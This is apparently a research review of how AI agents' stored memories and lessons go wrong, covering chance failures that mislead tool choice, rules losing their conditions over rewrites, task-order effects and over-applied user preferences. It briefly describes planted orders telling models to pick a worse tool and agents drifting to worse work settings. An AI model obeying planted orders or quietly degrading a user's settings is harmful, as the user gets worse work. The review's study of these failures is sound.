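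Discarding all lessons from failures would lose useful information. Ouyang and colleagues reported a success rate of 39.0% on the 187 shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both. The last two figures differ by only six tasks, which could easily be luck. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) offers a larger comparison, with 720 tasks per condition. Agents answered 68.1% of requests correctly without memory, 71.0% with lessons from failures, 72.2% with lessons from successes and 73.2% with both. Lessons from failures helped agents find more of the tools they needed, while lessons from successes reduced wasted calls. However, a tool call in this test failed only if the agent chose a tool or parameters that didn't match the reference solution. No call failed by chance, so the test can't show how well the method copes with bad luck.

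Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found that agents on two sets of simulated tasks did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone. But with only the failure lessons, agents also failed 9.3% and 9.4% of the tasks they usually solved without memory, the highest rates in the comparison. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, because agents don't perform identically each time.

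Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures across five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the failed runs with successful ones and traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 20% of all the failures the lesson was wrong, and in others the agent applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation or misused it.

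### Lessons from Luck: a test with random outcomes

Unlike these studies, Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, separated bad decisions from unlucky ones by writing the runs himself. He created 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. A log listed the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its runs, and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

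For every task, Nakayashiki scripted four previous runs. The agent chose the better tool in two runs and the worse tool in the other two, and each tool succeeded once and failed once. The failures were temporary errors that revealed nothing lasting about the tool. A model then wrote lessons from each run using instructions from ReasoningBank's public code. The instructions had small changes, including one that let the model name the tools.

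A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory, and had to name the tool it would call first in the next run. The memory item could be the lesson from that run, the lesson from the run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki had fixed and published the analysis plan beforehand.

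An example log in the paper shows how little one failure should matter. An export tool called Ellery had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%), and an alternative called Zanric in 145 of 240 (60.4%). Ellery then failed with a message that a service was "temporarily unavailable". That lowered its success rate to 83.8% (202 of 241), still far above Zanric's. An agent that switched to Zanric after this one failure could expect about 40 failed exports in a hundred instead of 16.

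The example log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events, which ruled out a permanent breakdown. Half of the 256 logs included such a statement. Without it, an agent might reasonably suspect a permanent breakdown. With Ellery's figures, switching becomes the better choice once the probability of a breakdown exceeds 28%. One failure multiplies the odds of a breakdown by about six, so the agent would have needed to put that probability at about 6% before the run. That initial estimate is hard to justify, because every prompt described both tools as operational that day and the log as stable for months.

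The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool for the next run after the previous run had used the better one:

| Item in memory | Previous run failed | Previous run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% |

With an irrelevant fact in memory, the models almost always ignored the failure, as they should. The lesson from the failure made them choose the worse tool far more often, even though every observation in it was already in the prompt. Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the reported result affected their choices with a lesson than with the irrelevant fact. The difference is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points, which he writes as +0.112.

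The effect was +0.042 when the log included a statement that failures were independent and +0.181 when it did not. Only the smaller figure represents clear mistakes, since a cautious agent might suspect a fault when the log is ambiguous. But models given an irrelevant fact had equally ambiguous logs and hardly ever switched, so doubt alone did not change their choice.

The lesson also had little effect when the prompt reported that the previous run had succeeded. One possible explanation is that the model counted the failure twice, because it read about it in both the report of the previous run and the lesson. The prompt described the memory only as coming from earlier runs, so a model could have taken the lesson for additional experience. Nakayashiki did not include a memory item that restated the failure without advice, so his results can't separate the effect of the advice from that of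 the repetition.

Lucky successes had almost no such effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, the models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact, and the main measure was +0.002. The log may have prevented the mistake by showing that the other tool was better. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. The result therefore doesn't prove that lessons from lucky successes are harmless.

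### How the lessons misled the models

The average of 11.6% combines very different results across models. Six of the eleven showed the effect, and Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs after a chance failure. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so in 5.1% and 3.1% of runs, too rarely to meet the standard of proof Nakayashiki set in advance. Each model read only lessons it had written, so the differences could come from the writing, the reading or both.

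One of Qwen's lessons was to try the other backup tool immediately, in the same run, if the first failed. This is reasonable advice for recovering from an error, but the model then applied it to the next day's first call, when nothing had failed yet. It gave the stored guidance as its reason and even mentioned that failures were independent.

Grok 4.7 wrote a general rule against relying on base rates after one failure by a tool that had worked in 155 of 180 runs. It called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check" and advised against choosing a tool from long-run averages alone. For the next run, the model chose a rival tool that had worked in only 119 of 180 runs.

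Checking lessons for the name of the worse tool would not have caught this. None of Grok's lessons from these failures named the worse tool, yet Grok chose it in 10.5% of the runs that followed. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons and never chose it. In one lesson, Claude explained that a single failure is normal for a tool that fails about once in eight runs, and recommended keeping the more reliable tool.

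A security test with planted orders could also miss the problem, because a model that resists a suspicious command may still trust a plausible explanation. Kimi K3 never obeyed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, and Grok obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 cases, but both followed their own misleading lessons in more than a tenth of runs after a chance failure.

### Two remedies and where they failed

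Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, not to treat a single outcome as evidence by itself that the decision was right or wrong, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second replaced both of ReasoningBank's instructions with one neutral instruction and asked the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The model still saw how the run had ended.

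The table gives the share of next runs in which a model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

| Model | Original instruction | With the added note | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
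| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The note clearly helped Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. For Qwen and Kimi the improvement was small enough to be chance, and Mistral did slightly worse with the note. The neutral instruction clearly helped every model in the table except Mistral, and its average was lower than the note's. But Grok did better with the note than with the neutral instruction, so a developer would have to test both on the model in use. The neutral instruction also combined two changes, and the experiment can't show whether the common wording or the permission to change nothing helped more.

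One of Mistral's lessons suggests why the note could fail. After a database tool timed out, Mistral advised switching immediately to another tool whenever that error appeared. It did not call the original choice a mistake and even wrote that the first tool might be more reliable. A model could treat such a lesson as consistent with the note, which is about judging the decision rather than recovering from an error. The failure instruction in ReasoningBank's public code also includes a request for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which remained when the note was added.

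The most important gap in the evidence is that no failure in the study revealed a real fault, so a model that always answered "no change" would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the remedies block useful lessons as well as misleading ones. A positive control could use the same run with an error message stating that the service has shut down permanently.

The tasks were synthetic, and each model read one run's lessons once and named a tool without calling it. In practice an agent may read many lessons together, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. It may also lack the full log that these models could check, which would leave it with less evidence against a bad lesson. Nakayashiki did not test that case. The 11.6% is therefore an average for these models in this situation, and can't be used to estimate how often working agents make the mistake.

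### Wording the instruction and the lesson

A better instruction should let the model write nothing, but should also tell it which failures deserve a lesson. It could read:

> Read the record of this run and write at most one lesson for later runs. If nothing needs to change, write "no change". First decide whether each choice was sound, using only what the agent knew before the result. Then decide what the result adds. An occasional error from a reliable tool belongs in the log and needs no lesson. A closed service, a missing permission or a changed command is a lasting fact, and later runs should know about it even if the agent's choice was sound. If you recommend a change, cite the part of the record that supports it. State whether the advice applies only after an error within a run or also to the first choice in a new run. State how many runs support the lesson and what result would show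 it is wrong.

The instruction to judge choices by what the agent knew and the "no change" option come from Nakayashiki's two remedies. He also suggests that explicitly limiting a lesson to the run where the error occurred could help show where the misunderstanding arises. His note allows a different action only if the earlier decision was unsound, and the provision for lasting facts corrects this weakness. An agent can make a sound decision to call a service that has just closed, but it should still call something else on the next run.

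The request for evidence and conditions resembles the format in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, where every lesson has fields for its evidence, when it applies and how confident the model is. One of the paper's prompts also includes a warning not to "turn a situational concern into a universal rule". The paper's experiments did not test these parts separately, and the combined instruction above needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

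A program should also store a link from each lesson to the raw record of its run. Lee and colleagues compared agents that had only the lessons with agents that could also open the records, and told the second group to open them when a lesson came from a failure, conflicted with another or lacked detail. Access to the records raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2. It also cut the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5% on tasks the agents usually solved without memory. In one case, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a way of crafting an item in a simulation of Minecraft. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the method worked and ignored the lesson. An agent with the link may still not open the record, or may misread it.

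A bad lesson from Ellery's failed export might read:

> A 503 error from Ellery means its service is unavailable, so the agent should switch to Zanric. Past success rates don't show whether a tool is working now.

Each sentence sounds sensible, but the lesson leaves out both tools' records and doesn't limit its advice to the run where the error appeared. A model that reads about the previous day's 503 error in the next run's prompt can easily conclude that it should start with Zanric.

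A good lesson from the same failure would be:

> **The first choice stays the same.** Ellery had worked in 202 of 240 runs and Zanric in 145 of 240, so Ellery was the right choice, and it is still well ahead after one temporary error. Start new runs with the tool that has the better current record. If Ellery fails and the run allows another call, try Zanric in that run only. If Ellery fails three times in a row, check whether it still works. This lesson is based on one failed run and the log.

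It makes sense to check after three failures in a row, because a tool with Ellery's record would fail three times by chance in only about one in 250 sets of three runs. If the error message had instead been that Ellery had closed permanently, the right lesson would be to start with Zanric from now on. A developer can give the model both versions of the episode and see whether it writes a different lesson for each.

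## Keeping and revising lessons over many runs

An agent that works for months can write thousands of lessons, too many to be useful in one prompt. Many systems therefore have a model consolidate them by rewriting several episodes or lessons into fewer, more general ones. The model usually repeats this whenever new runs come in, working partly from its own earlier summaries.

Consolidation should keep details that recur across runs and drop accidental ones. But the model has to infer which details were accidental, and if it deletes one that mattered, later rewrites can't restore it unless the system kept the original record.

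### How a rule loses its conditions

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied consolidation with puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to a new grid. The six kinds of puzzle differed in which objects changed, such as the largest object or everything inside a frame.

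In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a lesson from four frame puzzles. The lesson was to erase the frame and everything outside it, keep the objects inside, and mirror those objects if the examples did so. A later version replaced the mirroring step with recolouring, and the final version replaced recolouring with moving the objects. The final version still explained which objects to keep, but gave no hint that they might need to be mirrored or recoloured.

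Small losses add up when a lesson is rewritten many times. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a given condition, the condition has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. GPT-5-mini rewrote its lesson about one puzzle 50 times. The puzzle was about the largest object, but by the end "max size" had become the "maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", and the lesson no longer mentioned size.

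### Repeated updates compared with a single pass

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of building a memory from the same records. The model wrote its lessons from all the records in a single pass, did this separately for each type of task, or updated its lessons step by step as records arrived. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the model scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower with step-by-step updates than with a single pass.

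One of their tests used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model received correct solutions at every update, so bad evidence can't explain its later failures. It still solved 18 or 19 of the puzzles after consolidating in a single pass, but only 10 after updating its lessons puzzle by puzzle for ten rounds.

The drop from 19 to 10 probably overstates the harm. The researchers picked these puzzles because the model had solved them, so part of the drop may be regression toward the mean. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with batched consolidation and 55.8% with step-by-step updates. The gap was about 14 points, compared with more than 40 in the original test.

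They also repeated the test on a wider set of 33 puzzles, each of which the model had solved in at least half of its ten runs without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round the average had hardly moved, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. Bad luck can't account for that many, because even with a one-in-three chance of solving a puzzle, the model would fail ten times in a row less than 2% of the time. On the other 22 puzzles, accuracy averaged about 83%. The lessons had made the model more reliable on some puzzles and almost certain to fail on others, which a developer who tracks only the average score would miss.

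### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues then gave four newer models full control over their own memory files and the largest available reasoning budget. The table shows how many of 50 test puzzles each model solved:

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

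All four models improved and then declined, but a model's highest score is partly luck, so some decline afterwards is almost inevitable. The same problem affects the paper's finding that seven published memory systems each fell from their peak in at least one setting. Comparing the last column with the first is fairer, and it shows that Claude Sonnet 5 still gained from its memory, GLM 5.2 scored the same and the other two scored lower. None of these differences exceeds five puzzles, so the table is better evidence that the benefit of memory fades than that memory eventually does harm.

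### What goes wrong in a rewrite

One cause of the damage is grouping experiences that don't belong together. After ten rounds through a set of 19 puzzles that included all six kinds, GPT-5.4's memory held a single lesson, about frames. The model then had to solve a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It got all ten test grids right without memory, but with the lesson it looked for a frame, tried to hollow out the objects inside and got none right.

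Lessons that lose their conditions cause trouble because they then seem to apply to neighbouring tasks. On ALFWorld, the more often a model consolidated its lessons on one type of task, the more they interfered with a related type. Narrow input also causes problems. When Zhang and colleagues kept giving a model one kind of puzzle, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A model can also generalise from its own mistakes. In one run, GPT-5.4 read its failed attempts along with its successful ones, and two of its five final lessons described how to shift the strokes of letter-like shapes, a rule that appeared in none of the puzzles. The researchers traced this rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs.

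To find out which part of an update does the damage, they gave GPT-5.4 one solved puzzle at a time and restricted what it could do with its lessons. The table shows its accuracy on new puzzles after 400 updates:

| What the memory contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add to or delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
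| Lessons added without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

These figures don't establish the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Preventing rewrites raised accuracy by 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation of the default method across ten runs. Hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20 points, which suggests that old mistakes were shaping new lessons. But hiding the earlier lessons didn't help when the model updated after every eight puzzles.

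Part of the harm comes from trusting the lessons too much. When the memory was damaged, a prompt found by automatic search raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. That prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and work from the examples first.

### Early luck and the order of tasks

Because earlier lessons influence later ones, two agents can do the same tasks and learn different things. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from tasks using an online map. The map sometimes failed to load directions, and the agent then estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance. It did this when asked whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh airport, answered yes, and passed the task. It stored the workaround as a lesson, and the earlier in a run it stored the lesson, the more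 often it used the workaround later.

A simple model shows how much chance can skew an agent's stored lessons. Suppose an agent has one stored lesson for each of two equally good methods, picks a lesson at random for each task, and stores another copy of the one it used. If it picks method A first, two of its three lessons then favour A. In the long run, A's share of the tasks is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The chance that one of the two methods ends up with more than seven-eighths of the tasks is one in four.

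Ye and colleagues measured the effect of task order on 812 web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini with the ReasoningBank method. Without memory, the agent completed 54.8% of the tasks. With memory and the benchmark's usual order, it completed 56.3%, a gain of 1.5 points that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). With memory and two shuffled orders, it completed 49.8% and 50.7%, on average about 4.5 points below the result without memory.

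The usual order happens to start with easier tasks. The agent without memory passed about 75% of the early ones but under 40% of many later ones. An agent that starts with easy tasks probably gathers sound lessons before it meets the hard ones, but real users don't sort their requests by difficulty. The loss did not occur on a second benchmark, where tasks also involved images and ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in both shuffled orders.

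Memory also seemed to make results less repeatable. The researchers ran each setting three times and compared the spread of results with and without memory, for two memory methods in 12 groups of tasks. The spread rose with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. With two other models, it rose in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12. Three runs give only a rough measure of spread, and about half the comparisons would show a rise by chance even if memory had no effect. The map example is therefore better evidence than these counts that early luck compounds.

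Some bad lessons came from poorly specified tasks. In one task, a shopping agent had to show the user something for teeth grinding. The agent gave medical advice instead of finding a mouth guard, failed, and stored a lesson about asking patients for their symptoms. Ye and colleagues then gave the scoring rules and any error messages from the web pages to the model that wrote the lessons, and told it not to recommend actions the agent couldn't take. This recovered 31% of the performance lost in shuffled task orders, but the agent still did worse than with no memory.

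### Keeping the original records

The safest option is to keep the raw episodes even after consolidating them, so that a developer can correct a bad lesson by going back to the evidence. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agent memory, warns that a compressed memory can look coherent while lacking the names, dates and identifiers needed for later searches. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design in which consolidation changes the agent's notes but never its recorded history. In an example from a game, the agent had noted which enemy killed it, then checked the death message and marked the identification as unconfirmed.

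Records can also be useful in the prompt itself. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory, 57% to 75% with three methods that write lessons, and 91% with a log of the individual runs. With only 16 runs from that log, it completed 77%. Ye and colleagues likewise got their best result on a set of business tasks from a method that shows the agent past runs as examples. Lessons worked better in some other comparisons. And in the puzzle experiment, the original solutions included working code. Solutions described in ordinary language gave 70.4% accuracy, about the same as the best set of lessons.

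Records alone can't be the long-term answer, because they grow without limit. If every run's prompt includes all earlier records, the agent reads 999 records on its thousandth run and almost half a million over all the runs so far. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared memory methods on simulated trading tasks. Giving the agent its unsummarised history used about four times as many tokens as giving it no memory, even though each sequence had only five learning episodes. The best of the methods that revised a document of instructions used fewer tokens than the full history and scored higher on both familiar and less familiar new tasks. Retrieving only a few similar records would also save tokens, but the agent would then depend on the search finding the right ones.

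### Consolidating less often, one type of task at a time

A model that consolidates several episodes at once can identify which details vary between them. In the puzzle experiment, accuracy after 400 examples was 43.2% when GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after every puzzle, 47.8% after every eight, and 59.0% after every 32. If the records are available, a developer can rebuild the lessons from all of them in a single pass instead of editing the previous version.

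The episodes in a batch should be of the same type. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons written separately for each type of task worked better than lessons written from a mixture. On a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks, a memory that kept merging old and new tasks finished 203 points behind one written from scratch for each task. The merged memory also collected over-general entries about five times as fast, according to a language model's assessment.

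Letting the model decide when to consolidate lessons does not work reliably. When GPT-5.4 had that choice, its final accuracy was higher than with forced consolidation if it saw one puzzle at a time, but lower if it saw eight or 32. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a system that instead consolidates only when related observations recur.

New evidence about one lesson does not justify rewriting the others. *Hippo* (2026) describes an update policy that keeps unaffected entries word for word. If two lessons conflict, the system states when each applies instead of blending them into a vaguer rule.

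### Counting evidence for and against a lesson

Each lesson should be stored with the number of runs that support it and the number that count against it. Without these counts, a model merging two lessons has no information to distinguish one based on 50 runs from one based on a single run. A merged lesson should also keep its links to all the original runs, or the system may count the same run twice in a later merge.

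An agent should compare a lesson's success rate with its own usual rate, because it often succeeds whether or not the lesson is sound. Suppose a sound lesson leads to success 80% of the time, while a useless one leaves the agent at its usual 50%. Each success then multiplies the odds that the lesson is sound by 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4. Starting from even odds, three successes raise the probability to 80%, and one failure after that lowers it to 62%. If the agent usually succeeds 75% of the time, three successes raise the probability to only 55%.

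Lin and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by comparing two memories, one that used a rule after a single episode and one that used it only after several episodes had supported it. On new but familiar tasks, both lowered the agent's score compared with no memory, by 0.460 with the single-episode rules but only 0.036 with the corroborated ones.

Waiting can also delay necessary changes. When the market in these simulations changed, agents with single-episode rules seemed to adapt faster, though the result was not statistically significant. A developer could require several episodes for a claim about how often something works, but accept a single diagnostic outcome, such as a notice that a service has closed.

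Later episodes can change how an earlier one should be interpreted. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent searched for an apple and a potato and ran out of moves before finding either. After later searches for such objects succeeded, its memory recorded that the early ones had failed because searching took too many moves. If the system had stored only the conclusion that the objects were missing, it would have had much less reason to revise that conclusion.

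### Testing a rule before keeping it

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each new lesson as a hypothesis that must specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how a program can check the result. The system then adds the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of cases. By default, these are 8 cases where the lesson should help, 16 designed to expose over-generalisation and 16 that the agent already solves.

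The counterexamples include situations that resemble the original one but don't meet the lesson's condition. The system keeps a lesson only if it helps where it should, fails on at most 5% of the counterexamples and does almost no damage to solved cases. If the failures form a recognisable group, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tests it again.

In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had looked useful, because they failed on counterexamples (23% of them on average) or damaged solved cases. Without the counterexamples, the share of kept lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. The method needs a program that can detect success, and a lesson that passes all 16 cases could still have a true failure rate of up to about 20%.

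Acceptance tests also reject good lessons. In the trading simulations, they cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent then missed an available improvement 16.5% of the time. The tests predicted performance on new tasks no better than a more permissive rule did, so they reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer changes.

A lesson written after a chance failure needs one more check, because the next attempt might have succeeded without it. Repeating the task several times without the lesson shows how often attempts succeed anyway.

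### Choosing rules by description length

Rules that pass their tests can still overlap or be too specific. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) chooses among them by minimum description length, which favours the set of rules that gives the shortest combined description of the rules and the data. Each added rule lengthens the description of the rules, so it has to shorten the description of the data by more than it adds.

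Their system compares each failed run with a correct one and has a model propose a rule that would have prevented the error. It does this separately for every failure, so the order of the failures can't influence the proposals. It then looks for a set of rules with a low total cost:

cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [*k* ln(*k*/*n*) + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *k*/*n*)].

Here *n* is the number of failures, *k* is the number that the rules fix, and α is the penalty for each symbol in a rule. The bracketed term is the amount of information needed to record which failures the rules fix.

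If the rules fix 18 of 20 failures, the data part of the penalty is 6.50, and if they fix 17, it is 8.45. A rule that fixes the one extra failure therefore lowers the data part by 1.95. If each symbol adds 0.2 to the penalty, an eight-symbol rule adds 1.60 and is kept, while a 12-symbol rule adds 2.40 and is removed. But if one 12-symbol rule fixes the same failures as three eight-symbol rules, replacing the three with it lowers the total penalty by 2.40.

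The formula works properly only if the rules already fix more than half of the failures. Below that point, fixing fewer failures shortens the description of the data. Going from five fixed failures to four, for example, lowers the description length from 11.25 to 10.01, so deleting a useful rule would improve the score. Gao and colleagues avoid this by starting with a set of rules that fixes many failures, then removing or generalising one rule at a time.

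They tested the method with a small Llama 3.2 model on two sets of tool-use tasks:

| Rules given to the model | ToolHop accuracy | BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| All proposed rules | 27.6% | 54.8% |
| Rules merged by a language model | 27.5% | 52.1% |
| Rules chosen by description length | 31.1% | 56.6% |

Compared with leaving the list alone, asking a language model to merge the rules did not improve results on ToolHop and made them worse on BFCL. Choosing which rules to keep by description length removed 5 of 72 rules on ToolHop and 30 of 151 on BFCL, and accuracy rose on both.

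Short rules can also carry over to new situations better than records do. On ToolHop tasks with tools that had not appeared in training, the model's accuracy was 35.1% without help, 37.9% with similar past examples in its prompt and 43.1% with the chosen rules. However, the description-length formula counts only failures, so it can't detect a rule that makes the agent worse at tasks it already solves. The chosen rules still need to be tested on those tasks.

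## Inferring a user's habits from a few events

Lessons about people are harder for an agent to check than lessons about a tool, which it can test by calling the tool again. If an agent wrongly concludes that a user likes golf and keeps suggesting golf holidays, the user may ignore the suggestions, which leaves no failed run to learn from.

The Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a press report from May 2026, describes what can happen when chatbots remember personal details between conversations. Its cases involve three errors: inferring a trait the user doesn't have, applying a real preference to something it doesn't concern, and relying on a preference the user no longer has. Waiting for more evidence helps prevent the first error, but it doesn't show where a real preference applies. For example, a man's divorce may be irrelevant to his calendar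 even if he has mentioned it ten times.

### Traits the user never had

Google's assistant Gemini can draw on a user's email, photos and search history if the user turns on a feature called Personal Intelligence. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a mistaken inference from this data. Hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to infer that he loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son.

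Hundreds of photos from a golf course are far from independent evidence that a user loves golf, because they share one cause. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users love golf and another 50 have a child who plays. Golfers seldom photograph their own games, so only 10 of them have hundreds of photos from a golf course, compared with 20 of the parents. The chance that a user with such an album loves golf is then 10 in 30, or one third. Another hundred photos would hardly change that, because the parents keep taking them too. A different kind of fact, such as who appears in the photos, would help much more. If the same child appears in most of the photos for 18 of the 20 parents but only 1 of the 10 golfers, finding such a child in a user's album lowers the chance to 1 in 19, or about 5%.

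The press report describes a more worrying case, in which a parent asks a chatbot about ADHD symptoms in a child, and weeks later the chatbot tailors its productivity advice as if the parent had attention problems. Google's longer account of its feature, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), lists similar mistakes, such as suggesting heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets for a brother's birthday. Gemini may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day. The records in these cases accurately show what the user did, but the user may have done it for any number of reasons.

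Fiction can mislead an assistant in the same way. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on 2,500 real dialogues between people and chatbots, including whether an assistant can tell a user's real details from role-play. If a middle-aged professional once played a student, for example, the assistant shouldn't put the student's details in his résumé. Xiao and colleagues found that models were unreliable at inferring traits that users had only implied.

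### Real preferences in the wrong place

The Hindustan Times reported on Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, who told his chatbot that he and his wife had separated so that it would leave her out of a travel plan. The chatbot then linked the divorce to his busy schedule and to a frustrating day at work. It also brought up his diet when he wanted restaurant tips for a trip on which he didn't intend to diet. The same report describes a British expat in New Jersey who got a recommendation for a "proper pint" although he preferred American dive bars. Google calls this "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a coffee lover whose trip to Australia turns into a tour of coffee shops.

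Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, measured how much memory contributes to the problem. They wrote 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people and put them to six models, testing each model without memory and with each of four memory systems. Some questions had nothing to do with the user. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and a good answer leaves out cooking. Other questions tested whether the model agreed with the user's false beliefs or gave nearly the same answer to different questions.

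Adding a memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, and higher scores are better. The last column shows how well the model recalled a user's history in a separate test.

| Memory system | Restraint on unrelated questions | Overall restraint | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 83.1 | not tested |
| Plain search of past conversations | 77.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
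| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

MEMOS and MemU, which summarise what a person is like, recalled more than the plain search but showed less restraint. Mem0 did worse than the plain search at both, so poor restraint doesn't always come with better recall. The memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant. After adjusting for length, the models' attention to those entries was more than twice their attention to the question.

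The overall figures probably exaggerate the harm. Just over half of the questions measure how similar a model's answers are, and answers that rightly use the same preference will be more alike. The unrelated questions are a cleaner test because the model has no good reason to mention the user's life when answering them. Hu and colleagues also tried several ways of filtering or condensing the memories. The more effective ones raised restraint by up to 20% but often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5%. The methods that left recall intact raised restraint by at most 6.7%.

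Replacing a user's full history with a short written memory can also improve a model's restraint. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested newer models on 200 simulated users, whose histories they built from over a million anonymised social media events. On three kinds of question where the model should hold back, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% with the full history in its prompt and 71.0% with the written memory, while Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 57.0% to 69.9%. Gemini's biggest gain came when the history included something private, such as a miscarriage or a job loss. It leaked private information in 36.6% of those cases with the full history and 6.5% with the written memory.

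Each model had written its own memory. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the two memories, both models showed more restraint with the one GPT-5.5 had written, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. A developer who changes the model that writes the memories should therefore test restraint again, even if the model that answers the user stays the same.

### Private habits that affect professional work

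A bad tool setting chosen by an agent is harder to notice than an unwanted recommendation, because users rarely inspect the settings. For *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues wrote 105 work tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and gave the agent five or six memories about the user's private life. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and one of its memories is that the user skims novels. The agent should choose the "comprehensive" data check, but the memory may nudge it towards the "quick" one.

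When given sets of memories that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift, the eight models changed an average of 38% to 83% of the critical settings for the worse. They changed only 5% to 12% when the memories were equally mundane but revealed no such trait.

These figures are close to a worst case, as Dabas and colleagues acknowledge, and don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. A language model had reworked the scenarios over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the effect also came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" appearing in both a memory and a setting. When the researchers paired each task with memories written for a different one, the excess over neutral memories shrank but remained large, falling from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4.

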